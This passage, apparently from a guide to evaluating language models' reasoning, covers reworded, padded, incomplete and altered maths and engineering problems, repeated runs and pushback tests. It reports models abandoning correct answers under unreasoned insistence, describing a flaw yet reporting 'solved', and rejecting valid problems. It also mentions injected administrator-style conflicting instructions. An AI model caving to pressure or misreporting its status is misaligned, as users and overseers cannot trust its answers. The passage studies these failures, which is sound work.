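The program that read the answers also caused errors, because two thousand is written 2.000 in French and the program read the dot as a decimal point. Fixing the number format raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. As with MathCheck, the automatic check missed some faults. One translation had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and the researchers found it only by reading, because most models had inferred the intended meaning. A tester therefore needs to read all the flagged variants and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

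### Why "all versions correct" exaggerates differences

Testers often report the share of problems for which a model gets every version right. This measure magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p has a p^k chance of getting all k versions right. With six versions, 95% accuracy gives 0.95^6 = 74% and 86% accuracy gives 0.86^6 = 40%, so a 9-point gap in accuracy becomes a gap of about 33 points.

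In *FormInv*, DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate and got every version right for 82% of the theorems. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 86.0% and 50%. To see how much of this 32-point gap followed from the difference in accuracy alone, Thomas and Thomas kept each model's number of errors but shuffled them at random among the statements, 10,000 times. Shuffling produced a gap of 40 points, larger than the actual gap.

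A model that failed one version of a theorem was more likely to fail another. This left more theorems without any errors than in the shuffled data, so the models' all-correct scores were about 9 points higher on average.

The correlation of −0.965 between accuracy and sensitivity to rewording also largely follows from how sensitivity is calculated. The sensitivity score for a theorem is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its versions that the model gets right. When p is above one half, the score falls as p rises. On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the correlation was −0.415 and not statistically significant. The differences between the eight families also disappeared on the harder theorems, where every family had a failure rate of 28 to 35%.

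### The flip rate among known items

The flip rate, which Thomas and Thomas call the conditional inconsistency rate, allows a fairer comparison because it leaves out problems that a model can't solve in their original form. They excluded the variants the audit had flagged and compared the models on the 43 theorems that every model had accepted in the original wording. The flip rate ranged from 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku 4.5.

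Of the full set of 103 theorems, all the models knew 84. DeepSeek V3 flipped on 9.5% of those 84 and Haiku on 41.7%. The gap is still large, but Haiku's rate is about four times DeepSeek V3's, down from nine times on the original 50 theorems. The full set includes those 50, so it is only partly an independent check.

The flip rate controls for difficulty but still grows with the number of variants. If failures are independent and each theorem has six variants, a model that fails 1% of the variants flips on 6% of the theorems, and one that fails 10% flips on 47%. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable, so testers should also report the failure rate per variant.

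To separate flips from run-to-run variation, Thomas and Thomas turned on random sampling and asked each question eight times. They counted a flip as systematic if the model got the variant right in at most a quarter of the runs. Haiku flipped systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10.6%. Including the less stable flips added only about two percentage points to each figure, so most flips were repeatable.

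The uncertainty was too large to rank most of the other models. Haiku's 95% confidence interval (23% to 50%) overlaps with DeepSeek R1's (8% to 31%), although Thomas and Thomas describe Haiku's as separate from every other model's.

The Putnam results show why each version of a problem should be run more than once. Hao and colleagues report that after renaming, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form. For a model that had solved half the problems, those failures alone would lower accuracy by 20 points. Accuracy fell by only a few points, so the models must have newly solved nearly as many problems as they lost. Hao and colleagues ran each version once, so a good part of that 40% may be run-to-run variation on problems the models solve only some of the time.

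**True and false statements.** Every theorem in the main test is true, so a model that tends to answer TRUE would look consistent. Thomas and Thomas therefore made a false version of each of the 50 theorems with one small edit, such as dropping a condition, and had both versions reworded. A model that always answered TRUE would score 50% across the true and false statements, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 89.3%.

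Both models changed their answers less often on false statements than on true theorems. Haiku reversed 14.6% of its correct rejections and 39.6% of its correct acceptances. For Sonnet, the rates were 6.7% and 12.8%. Thomas and Thomas conclude that rewording more often makes a model reject a true theorem it had accepted than accept a false statement. However, undetected errors in the rewordings could produce the same pattern, because a careless edit easily makes a true theorem false but seldom makes a false statement true.

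The larger study of false statements didn't include DeepSeek V3, the model with the lowest flip rate. In an earlier pilot, Thomas and Thomas gave eight models five false theorems in five wordings each. DeepSeek V3 accepted 8 of the 25 statements, more than any other model, and Haiku accepted 2. Some of the gap between the two models on the true theorems may therefore come from DeepSeek V3's greater tendency to answer TRUE.

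The ranking of the models also depends partly on which families of change the test includes, because no model was best in all eight. When the direction of a comparison changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the items and GPT-4o failed none. When a definition was unpacked, GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Sonnet failed 6.0%.

These reversals rest on very few answers. The percentages for comparisons imply only 12 items, of which Sonnet failed two. On the larger set of theorems, its failure rate halved to 8.3%, which fits two failures in 24. For unpacked definitions, the gap would be five failures against three in 50. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the most extreme reversals because they involve the two smallest families. A tester can still follow their advice to report each family separately, but ranking models within a family takes far more than a dozen items.

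### Other tests of equivalent problems

Other researchers have also found that models score lower on restated problems than on the originals. They disagree about whether larger models are more consistent across versions, and they use "invariance" to mean different measurements.

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 19 science and maths problems, each in eight versions. These included a paraphrase, a reordering, longer and shorter texts, and the same problem presented as an exam question or a business task. Although the title refers to agents, the models' only task was to solve written problems step by step.

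The researchers report that smaller models were more stable than larger ones from the same family, but their figures are mixed. They counted a response as stable if its score differed from the original by less than 0.05.

| Family | Smaller model, stable responses | Larger model, stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% (30B) | 69.7% (235B) |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% (70B) | 67.1% (405B) |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% (20B) | 64.5% (120B) |

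By this measure, the larger model was more stable in two of the three families. The smaller Hermes model did better than the larger one when judged by the average size of the change. The results don't show that scale consistently improves or reduces stability.

The scores are also hard to interpret because they measure how closely a solution's text resembles a reference solution, not whether the answer is right. A correct solution written in business language could lose points. De Zarzà and colleagues ran each version only once with random sampling on, so the figures mix the effect of rewording with run-to-run variation. Of the eight versions, the one that added a contrasting scenario caused the largest drops, but the researchers concede that it does not strictly preserve the meaning.

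*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms and 15 models. It reports that restating the problems lowered accuracy by 1 to 5% for strong models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. Most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, compared with over 48% for the best systems and over 98% for people.

These consistency figures depend heavily on accuracy. If "fully consistent" means getting all four forms right, a model that scores below 5% misses at least one form in more than 95% of the problems, so it must get at least about 24% of all its answers wrong, however its errors are distributed. If errors were independent, a consistency score of 48% would correspond to about 83% accuracy on each form, and 98% to about 99.5%. People would still be well ahead, but by about 16 points in accuracy rather than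 50 in consistency.

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested models on versions of GSM8K and MATH problems in which the numbers change but the method doesn't. They call these versions isomorphic, meaning that they share a structure, but the correct answers change too, so these problems are altered variants. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.3% on the originals and 72.6% on the new versions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell from 97.0% to 73.8%.

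Some of that drop comes from faulty items. About 8% of the new GSM8K versions and 17% of the MATH ones have the wrong answer in the key, though Zhou and colleagues say that removing them changed the drops only modestly. New numbers can also add a rounding step that the original problem didn't need. A question about the minimum number of books has a whole-number answer with the original figures, but new figures may give 7.3, which the solver must round up. Between 6 and 9% of the GSM8K answers were wrong only because of rounding.

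Zhou and colleagues also trained two small models to solve problems by writing short programs. After training, the number of problems where Llama-3.1-8B solved the original but failed at least one new version fell from 431 to 212. The researchers describe the result as consistency without correctness, because the trained models tended to fail every version of the same problems. That description is a little too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the new versions. The gap between the two hardly changed, falling from 14.4 to 13.7 points. The improvement disappeared when the model reasoned in ordinary prose instead of code.

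The evidence on size is clearer when researchers compare models from one family and score the answers as right or wrong. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The larger models were more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. Letting the models write out long reasoning improved both, although some answers still changed between paraphrases.

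Tests differ in whether they let a model reason before it answers, which can make a large difference to the results. *FormInv* limited the models without built-in reasoning to 20 tokens (word fragments), so they had to answer almost immediately. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had no clear advantage on the main set but were the least sensitive to rewording on the 100 harder theorems.

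In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with and without written reasoning. They took MGSM problems that a model had solved without writing any reasoning, and paraphrased them. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the paraphrases without reasoning and 99% with it. In Telugu, reasoning made almost no difference (76% without, 78% with). They counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right, so even at 99%, the model could still get a paraphrase wrong on a single attempt.

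## Testing responses to noisy, padded, incomplete and altered problems

A tester can restate a problem, damage it, pad it, remove necessary information or change its solution, and the right response depends on the kind of change. The table uses the kiwi problem, in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190.

| Change | Example | Right response |
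|---|---|---|
| Typing noise | "Oliver pciks 44 kiwis on Firday" | 190 |
| Irrelevant statement | "Oliver's sister takes a size 38 shoe" | 190 |
| Missing premise | The tester deletes Friday's number | Say that there isn't enough information |
| Contradictory premise | "He picked 100 kiwis over the three days" | Point out that Friday and Saturday alone make 102 |
| Small edit that changes the solution | Sunday's number becomes half of Friday's | 124 |

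A model that ignores most of its input can do well on the first two rows alone, as it can on any consistency score. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B a robustness score of about 0.74 out of 1, although only about 1% of its answers exactly matched the answer key. Their formula awards up to 0.6 for correctness not falling, even if it was low to begin with. A program that printed the same wrong answer and the same reasoning every time would score at least 0.8. The edit that makes the answer 124 would expose such a program.

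### Irrelevant statements

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC, an early test of padding, from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem and varied the sentence's topic, the person it mentioned and the size of the number in it. In a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets, the added sentence might give a stranger's shoe size or the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station. Combining these variations produced 58,052 problems.

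The researchers checked by hand that the additions left the answers unchanged. They were less strict about whether the additions made sense. One added sentence implies that a character's father was 14 when the character was born, which might make a careful reader pause.

When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved 80.7% when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers instead raised it to 88.1%, so many of the errors probably occurred on only some runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of topic bears on a later dispute about what counts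 as irrelevant.

In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on maths problems with added statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, such as the clause about small kiwis. They called the set GSM-NoOp, after the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing. Accuracy fell from 94.9% on the GSM-Symbolic problems to 63.1% on these for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small Phi-3-mini. For some models, accuracy hardly improved even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were turning statements into operations without understanding them.

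Some of their examples support that conclusion better than others. In one, the question is how much Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices are current, so the answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is plainly a mistake. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation. But the word "if" suggests that the donation matters, and o1-preview and o1-mini took it into account when they answered $39.

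Apple didn't release the GSM-NoOp problems, so the 2026 replication used clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers had asked Claude to avoid ambiguity, yet GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. It accepted "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" as irrelevant because the question was about a later month. It rejected a clause stating that three of a basketball player's shots were worth two points instead of three, which would change a points total.

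Accuracy barely fell on the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, but the new clauses may differ from Apple's in ways that nobody can check. The two AI auditors also often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant (their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The replication removes most of the evidence that irrelevant clauses cause catastrophic failures, but with only 117 problems, it could easily have missed a real drop of three or four points.

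A tester can avoid much of this argument by generating problems from a graph of how the quantities depend on each other, and checking that no path leads from the added quantity to the answer. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to add controlled amounts of distracting information. They found that distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic, and that training on problems with strong distractors made models more resistant.

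### Noise and padding in graded amounts

One added sentence shows how a model responds to one dose of padding. Golsefid varied the dose, using the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote versions of each problem at five levels of severity, for example with more and more misspelled words. Each version then had to pass acceptance checks, which varied with the kind of change:

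- A program confirmed that the quantities needed for the answer were intact.
- A language model checked that the new text still implied the original.
- A language model acting as judge confirmed that any added material was irrelevant or, for questions meant to be unanswerable, that no answer existed.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed. The checks for meaning relied on language models, so here too a person should read a sample.

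A generator asked for heavy damage may produce only light damage. Golsefid therefore measured the severity of most versions after they were written:

severity = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of matching characters in the two texts and T is their combined length. If "2 hours" becomes "2 huors", six of the seven characters match, so the severity is 1 − 12/14, or about 0.14. The formula measures how much the text has changed, which may have little to do with how hard the problem has become. For example, adding a long, harmless paragraph gives a higher severity than a typo that obscures the key word. Golsefid therefore set the boundaries between levels separately for each kind of change.

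The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, with more weight on the more severe versions. The first row is unweighted accuracy on the unchanged problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Typing noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Non-essential padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
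| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unchanged problems. For GPT-4o-mini, that threshold is 71.4%. The model collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding, but did not collapse at any level of typing noise. Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of typing noise but never under irrelevant sentences or padding. An average over all the changes would hide this difference. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse under any of the three changes. None of the four models is close to the best available in late 2026.

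All four models collapsed at some level when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the problem, ranging from a hint to use the wrong operation to a line styled as an administrator's command. The answer key requires the model to keep to the original problem. That is clearly right if an attacker wrote the added instruction, but less clear if the user did, because users are entitled to change their requests. Testers who use such items need to specify who each instruction is meant to come from.

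### Missing and contradictory premises

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give an exact definition of a missing premise. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. Removing one premise, Pᵢ, creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

The full problem must have exactly one answer, and the reduced problem must have none or several. The second condition is easy to break by accident, because a deleted number can sometimes be worked out from the others.

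Fan and colleagues made unanswerable problems by writing formulas with undefined variables, attaching the question from one word problem to the text of another, or deleting a number that the solution needed. When the question did not match the text, GPT-4o declined to answer or asked for more information in 96.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84.3%. When a number was missing from a GSM8K problem, the rates fell to 46.9% for GPT-4o and 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote much more on the incomplete problems, averaging 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on the complete ones.

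Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed early that information was missing, but carried on and guessed what the user meant. Reasoning models were generally worse at declining to answer, though OpenAI's o1 declined slightly more often than GPT-4o. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overall pattern across 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Training models to reason reduced how often they declined by 24% on average.

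These models date from 2025 or earlier, and missing information may since have become the easier case. In Golsefid's test, the four models recognised 92 to 95% of problems that lacked essential information. They did worse on questions about values that nobody could know yet (36 to 74%) and worst on impossible premises, such as a box holding minus five apples. O4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected to only 7 or 8% of the impossible premises and usually calculated an answer for the rest. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at solving the original problems, objected to 47%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often it also objected to sound problems.

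Golsefid told the models to return a final numerical answer, which may explain some of the failures. It can't explain all of them, because the models received the same instruction when they recognised missing information.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

A much harder test from autumn 2026 separates noticing a flaw from reporting it. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version made impossible by a single change. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, and a gauge in the valid version shows this. In the impossible version, the gauge shows that end sinking by 2.84 mm. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer.

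Yang and Wang gave 14 models these problems without warning them about flaws. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions. Being better at solving valid problems didn't guarantee being better at rejecting impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems but rejected only 7 impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

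The valid versions show whether a model rejects problems because they are impossible. gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible versions, but it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, includes valid problems for the same reason and reports an over-refusal rate. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, instead marks a refusal wrong unless it addresses the mathematical flaw. The two methods work well together because a model can raise a specific but mistaken objection to a valid problem.

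Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". For the beam problem, Fable 5.1 noted that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it and calculated the lift. Such a reply is useful to an engineer who reads all of it, but a program that reads only the status gets no warning. Eight of the 12 cases were beam problems of this kind, where ignoring the gauge is a natural repair, so the pattern may be less common in other problems.

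Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name and explain any defect. The table shows the results, out of 30 pairs, for the three models that completed both tests.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible versions rejected, "flawed" | Both versions right, "cannot solve" | Both versions right, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
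| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

With the new format, the models rejected almost all the flawed problems, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 solved fewer valid problems than before. For Sonnet 5.5, this loss slightly outweighed the gain. The number of pairs in which the model handled both versions correctly reflects this loss, while the rejection rate alone does not.

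Opus 5 rejected 12 of the impossible problems, but in three earlier runs with the same prompt it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or its answers vary more than the three earlier runs had suggested. Either way, a single run would have been misleading.

Other studies also suggest that models detect more flaws than they report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often do not report this. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained a probe to predict, from the internal activity of six open models, whether a maths problem had a solution. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma-4-31B's written verdict matched the probe's prediction only 27% of the time. This rose to 76% when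 the prompt allowed the model to say that a problem was unsolvable. With the same permission, two models adapted to French or Greek also wrongly called many more problems unsolvable in the language they were adapted to.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a similar result differently. It tested models on matching people by their preferences, including some problems with no solution. Most models stopped identifying the unsolvable problems when the prompt no longer offered an empty answer as an option, and the paper concludes that they hadn't been detecting them through genuine reasoning. But a model that recognises an impossible problem and has no permitted way to report it would produce the same result. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by offering a "no solution" status without hinting that anything is wrong, and by scoring the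 text of the reply as well as the status.

Testers can also write impossible problems by accident. In one version of the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross in a boat that holds k people, under rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that when the boat holds three people or fewer, the puzzle is solvable only if N ≤ 2k − 1, so at most five pairs can cross in a three-person boat. An earlier study had kept the boat at three people, increased the number of pairs beyond five, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve the puzzle.

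### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set consists of a base item and variants that differ from it by a few words but have different answers. GSM-Symbolic swaps the numbers, which changes the answer but not the method. A harder edit changes the method too. Golsefid notes that MATH-Perturb, a 2025 test, compares simple and hard changes to competition problems.

In the kiwi problem, an easy edit changes Friday's number to 36, and the model can still double it and add. A hard edit makes Sunday's number equal to the average for all three days. This changes only a few words, but doubling no longer works, and the model has to solve S = (44 + 58 + S)/3, which gives S = 51 and a total of 153. A model that doubles Friday's number out of habit answers 190, so the tester can tell where the error came from. Good hard edits have this property, and the tester should write down the answer that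 the old method would give before running the test.

A hard edit can also make a problem more difficult, so a lower score may only reflect the extra difficulty. Edits that make the problem easier avoid this.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Well-known puzzles suit such edits because their solutions probably appear many times in models' training data. In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) gives the farmer a boat with three secure compartments, so one crossing is enough. A model that still lists seven crossings has reproduced the memorised solution.

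In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 famous puzzles. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

1. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, there is one fewer of each and there are two more maroon ones. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. The same holds for any other pair of colours.
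2. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, which makes the difference between them zero.
3. Differences change only in steps of 3, so two of the colours must start with a difference that is a multiple of 3.
4. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

Malek and colleagues changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes and can be found without any theory.

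OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but tried to adapt the famous proof. It calculated a quantity that never changes, found that this didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. That reasoning is incomplete, because the absence of one obstacle doesn't show that some sequence of meetings would produce such an island. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a success. Malek and colleagues had people read the solutions, and found that 38 of o1's 97 contained material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. In 22 of those, o1 got the wrong answer by repeating nearly all of the original solution.

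Every model did better on the original puzzles than on the trivial versions. GPT-4o scored 75.3% on the originals and 19.6% on the trivial versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.8% and 62.9%, and o3 scored 87.6% and 74.2%.

To test whether the familiar wording caused the failures, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All the models improved. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52% and o1 from 50% to 59%, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. But o1 still failed 41% of the rewritten puzzles, which were meant to be obvious and no longer resembled famous ones. Either it had difficulties unrelated to memory or some of the puzzles were less obvious than intended. o3 scored 73% on the originals of these 64 puzzles, 75%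 on the trivial versions and 80% on the rewritten ones, so there is little sign that memory interfered with its answers.

Newer models still have the weakness, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the errors on the altered versions, the model looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for one much less often than the others.

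To test for memorisation directly, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles would lower both scores, so this opposite effect is strong evidence that memorisation interfered with solving the altered riddles.

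A hundred people answered the same questions and did the reverse of the models, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. A question that ends "How is this possible?" suggests a trick, so a model that looks for one could be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants, but the form of the question alone did not mislead most of the people.

People and models did not start with the same knowledge, though, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. People who have learned an answer make mistakes similar to the models'. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this Moses illusion with models' errors on a riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be a boy's mother. Models often answer "his mother" even when told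 that the mother is dead. A fairer comparison would test people who know the original riddles by heart.

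## Testing stability: repeated runs, pushback and long conversations

A system is stable if it keeps the same conclusion when nothing relevant has changed. A tester can check this by repeating a question, objecting to a correct answer without giving a reason, or spreading one request over several messages, since none of these changes the correct answer.

### Repeated runs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

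pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the sampling temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. If the only two possible tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

Runs at temperature zero often differ, although in theory they should be identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Engineers at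 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), consider this the main reason why identical requests get different replies. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the reasoning trace may then differ too. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

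To measure run-to-run variation, the tester sends the same input several times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings, and counts how often two runs disagree. Average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions many times and both average 80%. System A always gets the same eight right and gives the same wrong answers to the other two. System B has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each run. A never changes its answers, while two runs of B disagree on at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions on average. If each system is run five times, A gets eight questions right in all five runs, but B gets about three. Taking the most common answer across many runs would raise B's accuracy but not A's.

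Models can score much lower when every repeated run must be correct. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), the small model Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.0% of a set of maths problems in one run at temperature zero, but 4.5% when all 16 sampled runs had to be right.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every configuration 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles and coding to writing sonnets. They compared 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and ten reasoning strategies applied to GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as asking it to write out its steps or having it search through partial solutions. On questions that require combining several facts, the top strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each once would have had almost a one-in-four chance of not seeing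 the better one ahead. The top model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of paired runs.

GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B resemble systems A and B in a milder form. Their average scores were almost equal (0.51 and 0.50), but GPT-5 nano's scores varied about 40% more between runs on the benchmark's standardised scale.

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variation in scores on individual questions by source. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of it. About a quarter remained after they allowed for the task, system, question, run and amount of text. This remainder comes from the same system scoring differently on the same question in different runs, and most of those differences cancel out in a run's total score. Some of the remainder may come from the grading, because another model, o3-mini, graded one of the six tasks.

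Potatmitis and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores in the strategies they tested, and they conclude that random sampling isn't the main cause of the spread. That may not apply to simpler uses, because some of these strategies call the model many times and small differences can build up. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found that temperature zero cut the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model gave a single reply to a complete instruction.

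The typical mistake is to run each item once at temperature zero and treat the result as the model's settled answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, explain why this misleads. If a model changes its answer after an objection in 20% of runs, its most likely reply still keeps the original answer, so a single run at temperature zero shows no problem. They sampled 20 replies per item instead.

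### Pushback

In a pushback test, the tester asks a question, records the answer, and then writes "Are you sure?" or asserts a wrong answer without giving a reason. The test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score on that measure. A sound reasoner should change its answer in response to evidence, not insistence, so the test also needs a matched condition that gives the model a good reason to correct a wrong answer.

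*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models responded to pushback when they were right and to evidence when they were wrong. If the model was right, the user wrote "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?". If it was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or a worked solution. In another version, the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

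| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under insistence | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user's "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |

The two Llama models changed their answers more often in response to insistence than to evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because they saw the evidence only on questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder for them. The quality of the evidence also matters. On questions about common misconceptions, the notes corrected only 7 to 17% of wrong answers, perhaps because some of the Wikipedia pages the notes drew on didn't settle the question.

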